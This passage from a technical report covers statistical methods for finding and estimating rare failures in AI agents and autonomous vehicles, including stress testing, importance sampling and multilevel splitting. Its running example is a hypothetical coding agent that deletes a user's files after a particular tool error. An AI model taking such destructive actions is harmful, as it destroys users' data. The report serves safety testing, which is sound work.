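where $\bar p$ is the average failure rate over the $n$ values and $s$ is the standard deviation of the rates. For the coding agent's 500 tool errors, $\bar p$ is 0.001 and $s$ is 0.022. With $\rho = 0.01$, the highest average is about 0.004. With $\rho = 0.081$ it is 0.01, which is the failure rate if the dangerous error is ten times more common than the tester assumed. A small value of $\rho$ thus covers a large mistake about a single error.

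But this method only reweights values in the sample, so, like Hayashi's version for unknown distributions, it gives no weight to a condition that has not yet occurred, whatever the value of $\rho$. The tester has to start from a list of possible conditions, including unobserved ones, and give each a positive probability.

Experimental results are mixed on whether a robust search should also choose $w$ itself. In one of Nguyen-Tang's experiments, drawing $w$ at random slowed or prevented convergence. In Inatsu's four-condition simulation, described in the last section, a search that had made no progress began to make progress when $w$ was drawn at random. Both experiments used artificial functions, so a tester might reasonably mix chosen and random values.

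### Objectives for the worst part of the distribution

A tester may also distrust the average, because it can hide a severe failure under uncommon conditions. Tail-risk objectives measure severity only in the worst part of the distribution of $w$. At a level of 1%, value-at-risk is the severity exceeded under only 1% of conditions, and conditional value-at-risk is the average severity over the worst 1%.

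The two measures can differ greatly. If severity is the coding agent's failure rate at each tool error, the value-at-risk at 1% is zero, because only one error in 500 is dangerous. The worst 1% of 500 errors consists of one with a failure rate of 0.5 and four with a rate of zero, so the conditional value-at-risk is their average, 0.1. At a level of 0.2%, it would be 0.5. Conditional value-at-risk therefore still counts a failure rarer than its level, which value-at-risk misses, but averages it with less severe cases.

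Conditional value-at-risk also allows for errors in the assumed distribution. At a level of 1%, it equals the highest average failure rate over all distributions that make no condition more than 100 times as likely as assumed. If the dangerous tool error went from 0.2% of errors to 20%, the average failure rate would be 0.1, as above. A tester who can say how far off the assumed frequencies might be can choose the level accordingly.

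Inatsu's method handles these objectives with the same Gaussian process. It first computes an upper and a lower bound on the outcome at every $(x, w)$. The average of the upper bounds is an upper bound on the average, the largest upper bound is an upper bound on the worst case, and both tail-risk measures can be bounded the same way. The search compares the settings that look best with those that might be best, and tests the one with the widest gap between its bounds. For $w$, it picks the value with the most uncertain outcome.

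That choice of $w$ ignores how likely a value is, so the search tries rare conditions as readily as common ones. Paul and colleagues tried the same rule in ALOQ and found it worked less well for averages. It seems the better choice for tail risk, since a rare condition can determine the whole result.

Inatsu proves that the expected regret per test goes to zero for the average, the worst case and both tail-risk measures. Inatsu also draws the multiplier at random in each step, so it doesn't have to grow throughout the search. With 1,000 combinations of $x$ and $w$, the multiplier is typically about 4. However, the theorem assumes that the true function is a random draw from the tester's Gaussian process, which is unlikely to be true when failures occupy a narrow region of an otherwise safe space.

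Robust objectives don't correct errors in the simulator's outcomes. Stenger and colleagues warn against fitting a controller too closely to simulated dynamics, and a tester can similarly report a failure that exists only in the simulation. Paul and colleagues suggest treating uncertain simulator parameters as further chance conditions, as they did with friction. This works for errors that somebody has thought to describe with a parameter. To find other errors, the tester has to repeat some of the simulated tests on the real system. A few dozen repeats may reveal a shift in an average severity score, but they will rarely reveal an error in a failure rate of one in 1,000.

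## Searching with pass/fail results and near misses

While every test passes, a tester has no basis for choosing one untested condition over another. To guide the search, the tester can measure something that differs between passing tests, such as how close each came to failure, or learn from a weaker system that fails more often. If neither is possible, the tester can choose a surrogate model and acquisition rules designed for pass/fail results.

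### Severity scores

Vehicle testers have several ready-made severity scores. One is the smallest distance between two vehicles during a run, which is zero if they collide. Another is the minimum time to collision. The time to collision at any moment is how long the vehicles would take to collide if they kept their current speeds, and the score is the lowest value during the run. For a written specification, the usual score is the margin by which the system met it. If a car must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians and its closest approach is 2.3 metres, the margin is 0.3 metres. A negative margin means the car violated the specification.

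Such scores give more information per test. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck's software in simulation. In one set of 300 runs, nine ended in a collision, and in ten others the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds. The other 281 runs still differed in their time to collision, so a search could rank them too.

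A score only helps if it rises on the way to the failure. In the earlier search over tool delays, the tester had tested 10, 40 and 50 seconds and was about to try 60. Suppose that test scores 2.0. Suppose also that the score counts how often the agent repeats a command while it waits, because the tester expects a confused agent to repeat itself. But the agent deletes the user's files only when the delay is 20 seconds, and then in half of the runs. At that delay, the tool's reply arrives just after the agent's first retry, and the agent mistakes the original folder for a leftover copy. After four tests, the situation is as follows:

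| Delay (s) | Score so far | Upper confidence bound | Chance of a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | untested | 1.35 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.5 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 20 | untested | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| 30 | untested | 1.88 | 0 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 1.53 | 0 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 2.14 | 0 |
| 60 | 2.0 | 2.43 | 0 |

The search repeats the test at 60 seconds. As long as the repeats score 2.0, the bound at 60 seconds stays at or above 2.0, while the bounds at 0, 20 and 30 seconds stay below 1.9. With a fixed multiplier, the search therefore never tries a 20-second delay. A tester who picked delays at random would see a deletion after 14 tests on average.

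Distance to collision is a safer score, because no collision can happen without the distance reaching zero. But it can still drop without warning, for example when a cyclist comes out from behind a parked van. A tester can check a score against recorded failures. If passing tests similar to those failures didn't score closer to failure than ordinary passing tests, the score is a poor guide. If there are no recorded failures, it seems sensible to reserve some tests for random conditions.

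### Adaptive stress testing on a commercial truck

Warner and colleagues used distance as the score in two searches on the truck. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway. At each moment, the search can add an error to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In real use these errors are chance conditions. The researchers modelled them as normally distributed, with a standard deviation that grows with distance and is 2 metres when the vehicle is 50 metres ahead. They meant this as an upper limit on how inaccurate the sensors are allowed to be.

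Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) to learn which errors cause a collision. At every step, the learner receives the logarithm of the error's probability density, which penalises improbable errors. If the run ends without a collision, the learner also receives

$$-5{,}000 - 1{,}000\,d_{\min},$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance to the nearest vehicle. A miss by 2 metres then costs 7,000 and a miss by 10 metres 15,000, so the learner can tell which passing runs came closer.

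The other method, diffusion-based failure sampling, trains a diffusion model, a generative model that turns random noise into realistic samples in many small steps. Here each sample is a whole sequence of position errors. The method simulates a batch of sequences, keeps the 30% in which the vehicles came closest, retrains the model on those and repeats. The results after training were:

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-density of the errors | Computing cost per collision |
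|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0 | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

The 2,000 random runs show only that the collision rate is probably below about 0.15%. The comparison with 300 runs makes the searches look more efficient than they were, because each had already used 1,000 runs for training. To tune adaptive stress testing, the researchers also trained 15 configurations for 300 runs each. This tuning mattered because two of the four learning rates they tried cut the share of collisions from 96% to 3%. Even so, both searches found collisions that random testing had missed.

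Adaptive stress testing found collisions that relied on much less probable errors than those found by diffusion-based sampling, probably because of its reward. The learner is penalized 7,000 for missing a collision by 2 metres, far more than for the improbable errors in an average collision, so it scores higher by using whatever errors cause a collision. Its collisions also resembled each other, a problem known as mode collapse. Diffusion-based sampling found fewer collisions, but they were more varied, and their errors were about as probable as ordinary random ones. Warner and colleagues examined nine of these collisions and classed four as unavoidable, because the truck could not have braked hard enough, and five as failures of the planning software. A developer looking for a first failure would prefer adaptive stress testing, while one deciding what to repair would probably learn more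 from the nine collisions.

The learned errors also caused a collision in all 100 runs with the cut-in 5 metres further away, and in all 100 runs with it 5 metres closer. The failure is therefore not specific to one exact scenario. The researchers did not test whether it occurs on a real truck.

### Learning from weaker versions

An earlier version of a system may fail often enough to show where the current one is weak. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea on a simulated racing car that must not hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that must not fall over. The tester could set the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track, but not the randomness in the run that followed. The trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 runs. Its training had taken 300,000 runs, so fitting a model to many falls by the final version would have taken more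 runs than the training itself.

The researchers instead trained a neural network on the failures that the agent had made while it was still learning. From the starting conditions and the stage of training, the network predicts the probability of failure. To search for a failure, they drew a batch of starting conditions at random, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeated this until it failed. The table gives medians over five agents for each task:

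| Task | Runs to a failure, random | Runs to a failure, with the predictor | Speed-up in runs | Speed-up in time, including the predictor's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times | 27 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times | 61 times |

Uesato and colleagues explain why this works by supposing that the failure rate is a product, $p(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ describes how difficult the conditions $x$ are and $h$ describes how unreliable the version $\theta$ is. Only $g$ matters for choosing the next test, since $h$ is the same for all conditions. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, it provides 1,000 times as many failures from which to learn $g$. The predicted failure rates for the final version can be badly wrong without affecting the search, as long as they rank the conditions correctly.

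For the coding agent, suppose an earlier version deletes files after ten of the 500 tool errors, including the one that still triggers deletion in the new version. Those ten errors are then a short list of the kind that made scripted tests worthwhile earlier. But the list is useless if the new version no longer fails on any of the ten and has a different fault instead. This could easily happen when the new version is more capable. If the earlier version was too weak to write a working deletion command, for example, testing it would not reveal which errors lead the new version to delete files.

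Repeating the tests that failed during training is less reliable than using the predictor. On the humanoid, it took a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure, far fewer than random testing but far more than the predictor. None of the old failures recurred for one humanoid agent, nor did any of the few usable ones for the racing car. An agent can learn to handle the cases it failed on but still fail on similar ones, which a predictor can find by generalising from the earlier failures.

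Later work extends the idea to other cheap stand-ins, or proxies, such as a simulator or a related control policy. Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, warn that partial knowledge of a robot makes predictions from simulation unreliable, and propose adding a limited number of tests on hardware. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, correct the proxy's score separately in each neighbourhood of conditions. They fit a surrogate model to the tests on the real system and estimate the severity near $x$ as

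$$\hat\mu(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat y_i - \beta s_i\big) + \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_j.$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the surrogate's prediction for the real system, $s_i$ is the proxy's score under the same conditions, and the second sum is over $k$ further proxy tests nearby. The factor $\beta$ reflects how closely the predictions and proxy scores vary together. Suppose the predictions average 0.30, the matching proxy scores average 0.50, and the scores from the further proxy tests average 0.60, with $\beta = 0.8$. The estimate is then $0.30 + 0.8\times(0.60-0.50) = 0.38$. If the proxy and the real system are unrelated in that neighbourhood, $\beta$ is near zero and the proxy has little influence on the estimate.

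On driving, robot manipulation and walking-robot tasks, this method found up to twice as many failures as the best alternative for the same number of tests on the target system. In some of these tasks, the target system was itself a more detailed simulation. The correction also depends on a surrogate fitted to only a few tests of the target system. If the system has passed them all, the surrogate cannot show that the proxy is missing a narrow failure region.

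### Modelling pass and fail directly

Some systems have no weaker version and no credible severity score. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, by Robert Moss and colleagues at Stanford University and the aviation company Xwing, presents a method for tests that return only pass or fail. Its surrogate is the Gaussian process on the logit scale described earlier. The researchers chose the roughest commonly used Matérn kernel, which lets the prediction change quickly between neighbouring tests, as it must at the edge of a failure region.

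Each round runs three tests, each chosen by a different acquisition rule. Let $\hat p(z)$ be the predicted failure probability under conditions $z$, $\sigma(z)$ its standard deviation and $\pi(z)$ the deployment distribution.

1. The exploration rule picks the conditions with the highest $\sigma(z)\,\pi(z)^{1/(\alpha t)}$, where $t$ is the number of the round and $\alpha$ is a constant. It favours uncertain conditions, at first mainly those that are common in use. As $t$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the deployment distribution stops mattering.
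2. The boundary rule picks the highest $\big[\hat p(z)(1-\hat p(z)) + 0.1\,\sigma(z)\big]\,\pi(z)^{1/(\alpha t)}$. The product $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is largest at $\hat p = 0.5$, on the predicted border between passing and failing.
3. The sampling rule considers only conditions where $h(z) = \hat p(z) + 0.1\,\sigma(z)$ is at least 0.5. Among those, it draws one at random with probability proportional to $h(z)\,\pi(z)$, so it mostly tests likely failures.

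With invented numbers for four conditions, and $\alpha = 1$, the rules choose as follows:

| Condition | Predicted failure probability | Standard deviation | Share of real use | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.4 | 50% | exploration, in the first round |
| B | 0.45 | 0.2 | 30% | boundary, in the first round |
| C | 0.90 | 0.1 | 19.9% | sampling, 99.7% of the time |
| D | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.1% | exploration and boundary, in late rounds |

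The surrogate's starting failure probability of 0.5, which looked too high earlier, helps the search keep exploring. Far from any test, $h(z)$ is slightly above 0.5, so the sampling rule counts unexplored areas as predicted failures and keeps testing them even after it finds a real failure. With a realistic starting probability of 0.001, the search would lose this benefit.

The researchers compared these rules with four ways of spreading 999 tests evenly or at random over the space. On a problem with two separate square failure regions, 48% of the tests chosen by the rules failed, against 4% to 5% for the alternatives. They then tried the rules separately on the same problem, with 90 tests and five repeats:

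| Rules used | Tests that failed | Coverage of the space (1 is best) | Error in the estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 0.23 | 4% |
| Boundary only | 41% | 0.06 | 94% |
| Sampling only | 71% | 0.07 | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 0.14 | 4% |

Moss and colleagues explain that without exploration, the boundary rule keeps refining the border of a single region. The 94% error probably comes from missing the other region. Exploration alone estimated the failure rate almost as accurately as all three rules together, and the difference is too small to mean much with only five repeats. On this problem, however, the combination found about seven times as many failures for a developer to study as exploration alone.

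The paper also describes tests of a neural network that detects runways in images from an aircraft's camera. The search set the angle of descent and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator. Of its 999 tests, 571 failed, compared with about six expected failures in 999 natural tests. The failures fell into several separate regions. The paper reports that the work was contributing to the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

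In another test, an agent moved along a line, unsure of its own position, and failed if it never decided to stop. The same starting position could lead to either a pass or a failure. The agent failed in about 0.04% of natural tests, but in about 9% of the tests chosen by the search.

All of these problems have only one or two settable conditions, and neighbouring tests within their failure regions mostly give the same result. Until the first failure, the rules still have to spread tests over the whole space, with more tests where real use is common. In five dimensions, this rarely finds a small failure region.

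### Attributes and expert judgement

The rules above need conditions with a natural order, such as an angle or a distance. The 500 tool errors have no such order, but a tester can describe them by attributes, such as which tool failed and whether the message mentions a file path. Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, searched this way for images in which a classifier fails to recognise a dog. They described each image by weather, location, time of day, the dog's colour and the viewpoint, which gave 1,032 sensible combinations. For each combination tested, a text-to-image model generated pictures and a second model discarded those that didn't match the description. The result was the classifier's accuracy on the remaining pictures.

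Bayesian optimisation found the 103 combinations with the lowest accuracy, out of 1,032, after about 300 evaluations. Choosing 300 at random would have found about 30 of them. Combinatorial testing, which aims to cover the combinations of a few attribute values with as few tests as possible, did little better than random. Evaluating every combination takes about 200 hours on a graphics processor, so the search saved roughly 140 hours.

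The search worked because results for some combinations of attributes helped predict results for others. If the classifier often missed blue dogs and often missed dogs at night, blue dogs at night were a good guess for another failure. When few results were available, the best predictor was a linear model, in which each attribute value adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Such a model would not reveal a failure that occurs only when several attributes coincide, if accuracy does not decline when just some of them are present. The failures were also common by this report's standards. The published accuracies include 98% for one combination and 66% for another, so a modest batch of images is enough to tell them apart. At a failure rate of 0.001, nearly every batch of that size would contain no failures.

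Generated images can also mislead. The image model tended to add sunglasses to dogs on the beach and umbrellas to dogs in the rain, so low accuracy on beach images may be due to the sunglasses.

For other failures, nobody can write a formula for severity, but an expert who sees the run can judge it. Parashar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-aware Discovery of Contextual Failures using Bayesian Active Learning*, fit a surrogate model to such judgements and choose tests to find a variety of failures. The expert can be a person or a language model. According to Deep Paper, a site that summarises research papers, the expert gives each run a separate score for each suspected kind of failure, and in one experiment GPT-3.5 judged driving runs from their logs.

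On a real robot arm that had to push a T-shaped block into place, the method found some failures caused by joint limits and others caused by the training data. In a driving simulator, it found that an object detector missed objects because of bad lighting, large distance or both. Telling these causes apart lets a developer repair each one separately. In the robot task, the researchers used one of the failures to supply better demonstrations for training.

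A judge's mistakes matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a language model judge wrongly reports a failure in 1% of harmless runs, and real failures occur in 0.1% of runs. In 1,000 natural tests, the judge will report about ten false failures for each real one. The surrogate will then predict more failures near the false ones, and the search will run its next tests there. Checking every reported failure by hand would prevent this, and is practical because there are few of them. Failures the judge misses are harder to catch because nobody checks the runs it marks as harmless.

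### Finding many failures instead of the worst one

If the tester knew the failure rate under all conditions, the quickest way to see one failure would be to repeat the test with the highest rate, because no other test is more likely to fail. Uesato and colleagues state this as a proposition. In practice, they varied the starting conditions instead of repeating one test, because the test the predictor rated most likely to fail might be a mistake.

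A developer who has seen that failure wants the next test to show something new. Suppose one candidate test is close to a known failure and has a failure probability of 0.9, but earlier failures already cover 90% of its neighbourhood. Another is far away, with a failure probability of 0.2 and nothing covered nearby. A rule that maximises failure probability picks the first, while one that multiplies that probability by the uncovered share picks the second, with a score of 0.2 against 0.09. Parashar, Zhang and colleagues use a rule based on this kind of coverage. In the robot task, the upper confidence bound instead clustered its tests at one failure, according to Deep Paper.

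Using several severity scores at once does not solve the problem. *Can Search Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure Revealing* examines searches that use several scores and keep the tests that no other test beats on every score. It argues on theoretical grounds that such searches cover failure regions inadequately, and supports this with experiments on a valet-parking system and a handwritten-digit classifier. This is unsurprising, because these searches drop a serious failure that is slightly less severe on every score than another, even if the two have different causes.

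Parashar, Luo and colleagues make their tests more varied at two stages of selection. They first select candidates that lie far from earlier tests or between groups of earlier tests. They then keep those whose corrected severity exceeds a threshold, sort them into as many groups as there are tests in the next batch, and run the candidate nearest the centre of each group. Above the threshold, more severe candidates have no advantage over milder ones.

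Some testers want a map of the whole space. In *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tu, Suo and colleagues divide the possible scenarios into safe, unsafe and unknown regions. Unlike a list of failures, this map also shows where the tester has no evidence either way. Other testers want to find new failures and estimate their rate in the same search, as Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2025) do in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*.

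Distance between conditions is only a rough measure of whether two failures are distinct. Warner and colleagues took 300 collisions found by adaptive stress testing and grouped them by the pattern of position errors that caused them, which produced only three groups. A typical pattern from each group caused a collision in every scenario in which they replayed it. Three repairs might therefore prevent most of the 300 collisions, so the number of failures is a poor measure of how much a search has found.

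Rules that learn from failures can also stop testing some conditions too early. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) compares six ways of dividing a budget among test scenarios, using 824 recorded runs of a tool-using GPT-4o agent. The adaptive strategies moved tests away from the 24 scenarios in which the agent had never failed. This is right for recorded runs, because those scenarios contain no failures to find. In live testing, though, a scenario with a failure rate of 0.001 would pass its first 20 tests 98% of the time and then lose its share of the budget in the same way. A tester looking for rare failures could guarantee every scenario a minimum number of tests.

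## Estimating the failure rate after a targeted search

A good search finds failures in a large share of its tests, but that share is a poor guide to how often the system fails in real use. Suppose a search has identified the dangerous tool error (the trigger) that can lead the coding agent to delete files. If the tester scripts the trigger in 20% of further tests, about 10% of those tests end in a deletion, and if the tester scripts it in 40%, about 20% do. The same agent deletes files in 0.1% of runs in real use. To estimate that rate from the tests, the tester has to correct for having made the trigger more common than it is in real use.

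### Importance sampling

Let $\pi(z)$ be the probability of conditions $z$ in real use, and $p(z)$ the failure rate under those conditions. The tester draws tests from a different distribution, $q(z)$, known as the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by $q(z)$ changes nothing, so

$$F = \sum_z \pi(z)\,p(z) = \sum_z q(z)\,\frac{\pi(z)}{q(z)}\,p(z).$$

The right-hand side is an average over tests drawn from $q$, with each result multiplied by the importance weight $r(z) = \pi(z)/q(z)$. The estimate from $n$ tests is therefore

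$$\hat F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(z_i)\,y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. For continuous conditions, the sum over $z$ becomes an integral and the probabilities become densities. The proposal must give some probability to every condition under which the system can fail, as Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) note in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*.

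For the coding agent, suppose the tester raises the trigger from 0.2% to 20% of tests and splits the remaining 80% equally among the other 499 errors. The trigger's weight is $0.002/0.2 = 0.01$. In 1,000 tests, the tester can expect 200 with the trigger, 100 of which lead to deletions. Each deletion counts as 0.01, so they total 1. Dividing by the 1,000 tests gives an estimated failure rate of 0.001, which matches the true rate. The other errors each have a weight of about 1.25, but they add nothing to the total because they cause no deletions.

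The benefit is a smaller variance. A natural test has a variance of $0.001 \times 0.999 = 0.000999$. A weighted test has a variance of $0.1 \times 0.01^2 - 0.001^2 = 0.000009$, which is 111 times smaller, because failures are more frequent and each one contributes less to the estimate.

| How the tester draws tests | Share of tests that fail | Variance per test | Tests to measure the rate to about 10% | Cost |
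|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural tests | 0.1% | 0.000999 | 99,900 | 99,900 |
| Trigger in 20% of tests, all errors scripted | 10% | 0.000009 | 900 | 4,500 |
| Trigger in every test | 50% | 0.000001 | 100 | 500 |

Some variance remains even when the tester scripts the trigger in every test, because the trigger causes a deletion only half the time. If the conditions fully determined the outcome, the best proposal would draw only failing tests, in proportion to how common they are in use, and the estimate would have zero variance.

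If the assumed deployment distribution turns out to be wrong, the tester can recompute the weights and the estimate without running more tests.

### A second trigger and defensive mixtures

Scripting the trigger in every test looks best in the table only because the figures were calculated for a system with no other trigger. Suppose a second tool error, unknown to the tester, occurs in 0.2% of runs and causes a deletion in 30% of those. The true failure rate is then $0.001 + 0.002 \times 0.3 = 0.0016$. After 1,000 tests with the first trigger, the tester would report 0.001 with a standard error of 0.00003. That estimate is about 19 standard errors below the true rate, and the test results would not reveal the mistake.

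Giving the second trigger a tiny probability is hardly better. If it comes up in one test in 100,000, its weight is 200. In 1,000 tests, it has a 99.7% chance of causing no deletion, and the estimate then stays near 0.001. In the remaining cases, a single deletion adds $200/1{,}000 = 0.2$, and the tester reports a failure rate of about 20%. The estimate is correct on average, but almost every individual estimate is too low and a few are far too high.

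For continuous conditions, the variance can even be infinite. Owen warns of this in his lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (2018), but also notes that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy. According to *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), the variance can be infinite even when the proposal closely matches the failures. For example, suppose a system fails when a normally distributed sensor error exceeds 4 standard deviations. The errors in failing tests have a mean of 4.23 and a standard deviation of 0.22. A normal proposal with the same mean and standard deviation almost never produces an error of 6, so a failure there would have a weight of about 1.5 million. In this example, any normal proposal with a standard deviation below 0.71 gives infinite variance.

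The usual remedy is a defensive mixture, which Hesterberg (1995) introduced in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*. The tester draws a share $\alpha$ of tests from the targeted distribution $s$ and the rest from the deployment distribution:

$$q(z) = \alpha\,s(z) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi(z), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r(z) = \frac{\pi(z)}{q(z)} \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

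With $\alpha = 0.2$, no weight can exceed 1.25, so the variance can be at most about 25% higher than with natural tests, however badly the tester chooses $s$.

For the coding agent, this means scripting the trigger in 20% of tests and running natural tests otherwise. A natural test takes 1 unit, so the average test takes 1.8 units, compared with 5 when every error is scripted. If there is only one trigger, measuring the failure rate to about 10% takes roughly 890 tests, or 1,600 units. The tester needs to know how common the trigger is in real use, but not how common the other errors are, because the errors the tester never scripts all have the same weight of 1.25.

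If the second trigger exists, the estimate now converges to 0.0016, but slowly. The second trigger still comes up in only 0.16% of tests, so its rare deletions account for nearly all the variance, and the gain over natural testing falls from 111-fold to about 2-fold. A run of 900 tests has a 65% chance of including no deletion caused by the second trigger. The tester would then report about 0.001 with a small standard error, as before. A defensive mixture prevents a permanent error, but a short series of tests can still miss some kinds of failure. Once the second trigger causes a deletion, the tester can script both triggers in 10% of tests each. Measuring the combined rate to about 10% then takes roughly 1,100 further tests instead of 29,600.

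The fixed part of the mixture can be something other than the deployment distribution. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) proves that the estimate stays unbiased when the tester mixes a learned proposal with any fixed distribution that covers the whole space and meets certain technical conditions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses a heavy-tailed distribution, which often produces extreme values, and gradually lowers its share during the search. Lowering that share close to zero would bring back the problem of the second trigger.

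### Proposals that change, and proposals over many conditions

A tester who improves the proposal between batches can still use all the results. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) draws part of each batch from the original distribution and weights every test using the overall mixture of proposals. Suppose the tester has run 500 natural tests and 500 with the trigger. The trigger has a probability of 0.2% under the natural distribution and 50.1% under the overall mixture, so any test containing it gets a weight of about 0.004, whichever distribution it was drawn from. If the trigger causes a deletion in one of the natural tests, that deletion counts as 0.004 instead of 1, which avoids a large jump in the estimate.

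If the results of the first batch determined the second proposal, the weight of an early test depends partly on its own outcome, which can bias the estimate slightly. The tester can avoid this by using the early tests only to choose the proposal, then estimating the rate from new tests.

Changing many conditions at once makes the weights unstable. Suppose a tester raises the chance of an error at each tool call from 5% to 20%. The weight of a run is the product of the weights at all its calls. The average squared weight, which is 1 for natural tests, is about 14 for runs of 20 calls and over 500,000 for runs of 100. For estimating an ordinary average, 1,000 runs of 20 calls give about as much precision as 72 natural runs. It is therefore better to change only the conditions that matter for the failure.

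Kruse and colleagues apply this idea to continuous conditions. Their proposals are mixtures of normal distributions that capture how the conditions vary together in only a few directions. They estimated the failure rate of a simulated fighter jet's ground-collision avoidance system under 202 random conditions, most of them errors in the roll and pitch sensors. On that problem and four others, their proposals gave more accurate estimates of the failure rate than ordinary mixtures of normal distributions. But each round used 10,000 simulator runs, far too many for most tests of AI agents.

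### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling needs a good proposal, and a tester who has never seen a failure may not have one. Multilevel splitting works towards the failure in stages. If $S$ is a severity score and $c_1 < c_2 < \dots < c_K$ are rising levels, with failure at the last, then

$$P(S \ge c_K) = P(S \ge c_1)\times P(S \ge c_2 \mid S \ge c_1)\times\dots\times P(S \ge c_K \mid S \ge c_{K-1}).$$

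Here is a ladder for a simulated car, with invented distances:

| Level | Closest approach to another road user | Share of tests at the previous level that reach it | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 10 m | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | under 6 m | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | under 4 m | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | under 2 m | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | under 1 m | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | collision | 0.1 | 0.000001 |

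The tester starts with 1,000 natural tests, keeps the 100 or so that come within 10 metres, and copies these until there are 1,000 again. To make the copies differ, the tester slightly changes the conditions of each and reruns it. A changed test replaces the old one only if it also comes within 10 metres, and a further random step stops improbable conditions from becoming too common. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each new sample is a random modification of the previous one. The tester then counts how many of the 1,000 tests come within 6 metres, and repeats the process for each smaller distance.

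The saving is large because a probability of 0.1 is easy to measure. Sinha and colleagues give formulas for the best case, in which the copies behave like independent tests. With $N$ tests at each of $K$ levels, of which a share $a$ reaches the next, the relative variance (the variance divided by the squared failure rate) is

$$\frac{K(1-a)}{aN}.$$

For this ladder with 1,000 tests per level, the variance of the estimate divided by the square of the failure rate is 0.054, so the standard deviation is about 23% of the failure rate. Getting the same precision from natural tests would take about 18.5 million tests. Splitting takes about 6,400 tests if one rerun per copy is enough to make the copies differ, and about 55,000 if each copy needs ten reruns.

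The method needs a severity score that rises as a test gets closer to failure, because a pass or fail result provides no intermediate levels. The tester also needs enough control to rerun a test under almost the same conditions. If the other road users moved differently each time, the random variation would hide the effect of a small change to one condition.

Even with a reasonable score, splitting can miss a separate failure region. Suppose the car also has a one-in-500,000 chance of hitting a cyclist who comes out from behind a parked van. If the cyclist comes out a second later, the car passes at a comfortable distance, so the tester probably discards that test at the first or second level. The later tests are small variations on the tests that were kept, and are unlikely to lead back to the van collision. The tester would usually report a collision rate of about one in a million when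 the true rate is three times that. Kruse and colleagues caution that Markov chain methods can need many steps to find every kind of failure. Repeating the procedure from new natural tests would help only if some of them happened to start close to the van collision.

### Finding failures and estimating their rate together

A developer usually wants to know both what the failures are and how often they occur. In 2024, Sinha and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo presented a method for finding both, called Bayesian adaptive multifidelity sampling (BAMS). "Multifidelity" means that it combines tests that differ in cost and in how faithfully they represent the system.

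Their data were 44,911 recorded segments of real driving, with 32 simulated runs of a driving planner for each. For each run, they took the time to collision at the worst moment. A segment's severity score was the 25th percentile of its 32 values, so that a few odd runs would not decide the result. They set the near-accident threshold so that 1% of segments, about 449, scored below it. A full test used all 32 runs and counted as 1 unit of testing. A smaller test used 5 runs and counted as 5/32 of a unit.

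BAMS then works as follows:

1. It spends 20 units on randomly chosen segments.
2. It fits a Gaussian process to the times to collision, using 12 numbers that describe each segment. From this, it computes every segment's probability $p_n(x)$ of being a near-accident.
3. It measures the uncertainty about each segment by $p_n(x)(1-p_n(x))$. It then chooses the tests that should most reduce the average of this over all segments, per unit of cost.
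4. It spends 15 units on these tests, refits the surrogate, and spends another 15 in the same way.
5. It draws about 2,246 segments with probability proportional to $p_n(x)^{2.5}$, runs full tests on them and estimates the rate by importance sampling.

The average in the third step is an upper limit on the variance of the estimated rate. Computing the variance itself would require a calculation for each of about a billion pairs of segments. The rule favours uncertain segments that resemble many others, since one test then provides information about all of them.

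The importance sampling in the last step keeps the estimate unbiased even if the surrogate is wrong. The table compares BAMS with some of the alternatives after the same number of final tests:

| Method | Share of near-accidents found | Relative variance of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| BAMS | 51% | 0.0085 |
| BAMS without cheap tests | 39% | 0.0097 |
| Same surrogate, but random cheap and full tests | 46% | 0.0143 |
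| Cross-entropy method, which refits the proposal to the most severe tests so far | 10% | 0.044 |
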